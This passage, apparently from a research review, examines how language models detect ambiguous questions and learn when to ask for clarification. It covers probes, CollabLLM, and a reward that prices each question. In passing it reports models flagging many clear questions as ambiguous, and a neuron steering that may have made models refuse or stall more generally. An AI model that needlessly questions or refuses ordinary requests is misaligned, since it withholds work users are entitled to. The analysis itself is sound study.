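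But the models were poor at judging which questions were ambiguous. GPT-4 labelled about 15% of the ambiguous questions and about 10% of the clear ones as ambiguous, a d′ of roughly 0.25. Other models identified far more of the ambiguous questions, but at least four of the ten also labelled more than half of the clear ones as ambiguous. If training only taught a model to act on judgements like these, it would ask many questions, often needlessly.

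Compared with people, the models also attributed too much ambiguity to shared names and too little to scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War means the whole of Europe or one battle. If training only makes models readier to ask, without improving their ability to notice gaps, trained models should show the same bias in the questions they ask. Nobody seems to have checked this.

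Measurements inside the models suggest a much stronger signal of ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of three small models as they read questions from AmbigQA. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of activity values, to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. With 400 training examples of each kind, the probes correctly classified 91 to 95% of new AmbigQA questions, a d′ of about 2.6 to 3.3. This is roughly ten times the d′ for GPT-4 when it judged questions directly. In some cases a single neuron carried most of the signal.

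The probe may have detected added detail rather than ambiguity. The clear questions were the ambiguous ones rewritten with details such as a date or a place, so a probe could tell them apart even if nothing in the model represented ambiguity. The signal appeared in the early layers, which fits this explanation, because those layers mostly capture wording, and wording doesn't reveal whether two American footballers share a name. The result therefore may not mean that the models represent far more ambiguity than their answers show.

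The researchers also altered the activity of a few neurons, and the models shifted from answering ambiguous questions towards asking for clarification or refusing. This shows that the neurons affect behaviour. However, the researchers derived the change by comparing ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer with clear ones, so it may have made the models more reluctant to answer in general. They tested it on 500 ambiguous questions, so the results can't show whether the altered models would still have answered clear ones.

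Results from PACIFIC, the questions about financial tables, are better evidence that training makes a model readier to use an ability it already has. When Gemma 2 9B was only prompted, it asked for clarification on 18.0% of the ambiguous questions and 4.8% of the clear ones. After Berant and colleagues trained it on PACIFIC, the rates were 42.9% and 20.6%. By this calculation d′, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart, was 0.75 before training and 0.64 after. The model could therefore already tell them apart about as well before training, and training made it ask on weaker evidence of ambiguity. However, these rates are averaged over different penalties for asking, which lowers d′ more for the trained model because it changed its threshold with the penalty and the prompted model hardly did. Training may therefore have improved recognition a little without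 raising the measured d′.

These two rates also don't measure the content of the questions, which did improve. In one example, a table lists "transition costs and project assets" under two different headings, and the user wants the year in which the amount was below 100 million. The prompted model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million" and then gave the wrong year. The trained model asked which heading the user meant and gave the right year. Training can therefore improve a model's questions even where it doesn't make the model better at judging when to ask them.

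### A habit that stays with its format

The released CollabLLM model asked clarifying questions about fewer than 5% of the vague requests in VagueBench. This is the best evidence that training produces a narrow habit, since a general ability to notice gaps should have led it to ask more often.

The scoring rules and the bare system prompt may both have lowered CollabLLM's measured rate of asking questions, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If CollabLLM needs Wu and colleagues' own system prompt to ask, the habit is tied to a format, but developers can easily supply the prompt. Running CollabLLM and the original Llama on VagueBench, each with and without the prompt, would show whether CollabLLM depends on it.

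CollabLLM's result on stories is also hard to explain by a very narrow habit, since a question about a story looks nothing like a request for code. That explanation is harder to dismiss for agents, because the transfer tests of HiL-Bench and PPP changed the question tool little or not at all, and HiL-Dynamics showed that the tool and its instructions strongly affect how often an untrained model asks. Ruling out a habit would require testing a trained agent on familiar gaps with an unfamiliar tool, which none of these experiments did.

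### Giving the model the price of a question

If training transfers some sensitivity together with a threshold that suits only the old task, it would help to be able to reset the threshold separately. Berant and colleagues' method allows this by putting the price of a question into the prompt. The reward for a conversation is

R = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

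with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model sees α and β before it chooses whether to answer, ask, or give answers for several readings. As under the value-of-information rule, asking pays when its price, α, is below δ, the number of points by which a question would raise the expected accuracy.

During training, the penalty α was 0, 2 or 20 and the penalty β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The software generated many conversations about each question under different penalties. For each pair of penalties, it found the course of action with the highest average reward across all readings of the question, and the model then learned from the best conversations that followed that course. Averaging across readings kept the software from favouring a course of action that succeeded only because the model happened to guess the right reading.

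On AmbigQA, the trained model asked in 55% of conversations when questions carried no penalty, 43% at a penalty of 2 and 18% at a penalty of 20. At penalties it hadn't seen in training, its rates lay smoothly between these. Prompting alone was less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties, asked more as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less, but its rate dropped only from 34% to 22%.

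A developer who moves such a model from trivia to customer service could change α to reflect the stakes instead of retraining the model. If a mistake does ten times as much harm in the new task and a question takes the user the same effort, dividing α by ten gives the right balance between harm and effort. PPP's agents adapt to users who want fewer questions, but those users state their preference in words and can't express how much harm a mistake would do.

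Changing α moves the threshold but not d′, so a model that can't recognise a missing database definition will only ask more or fewer poor questions. The model also has to estimate δ correctly on the new task, and it was far from perfect at this even on the old one. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best action, the model switched correctly in 45% of cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. Berant and colleagues tested new values of α on the same kinds of question, so we don't know whether a model would still respond sensibly to α in a task it had never seen.
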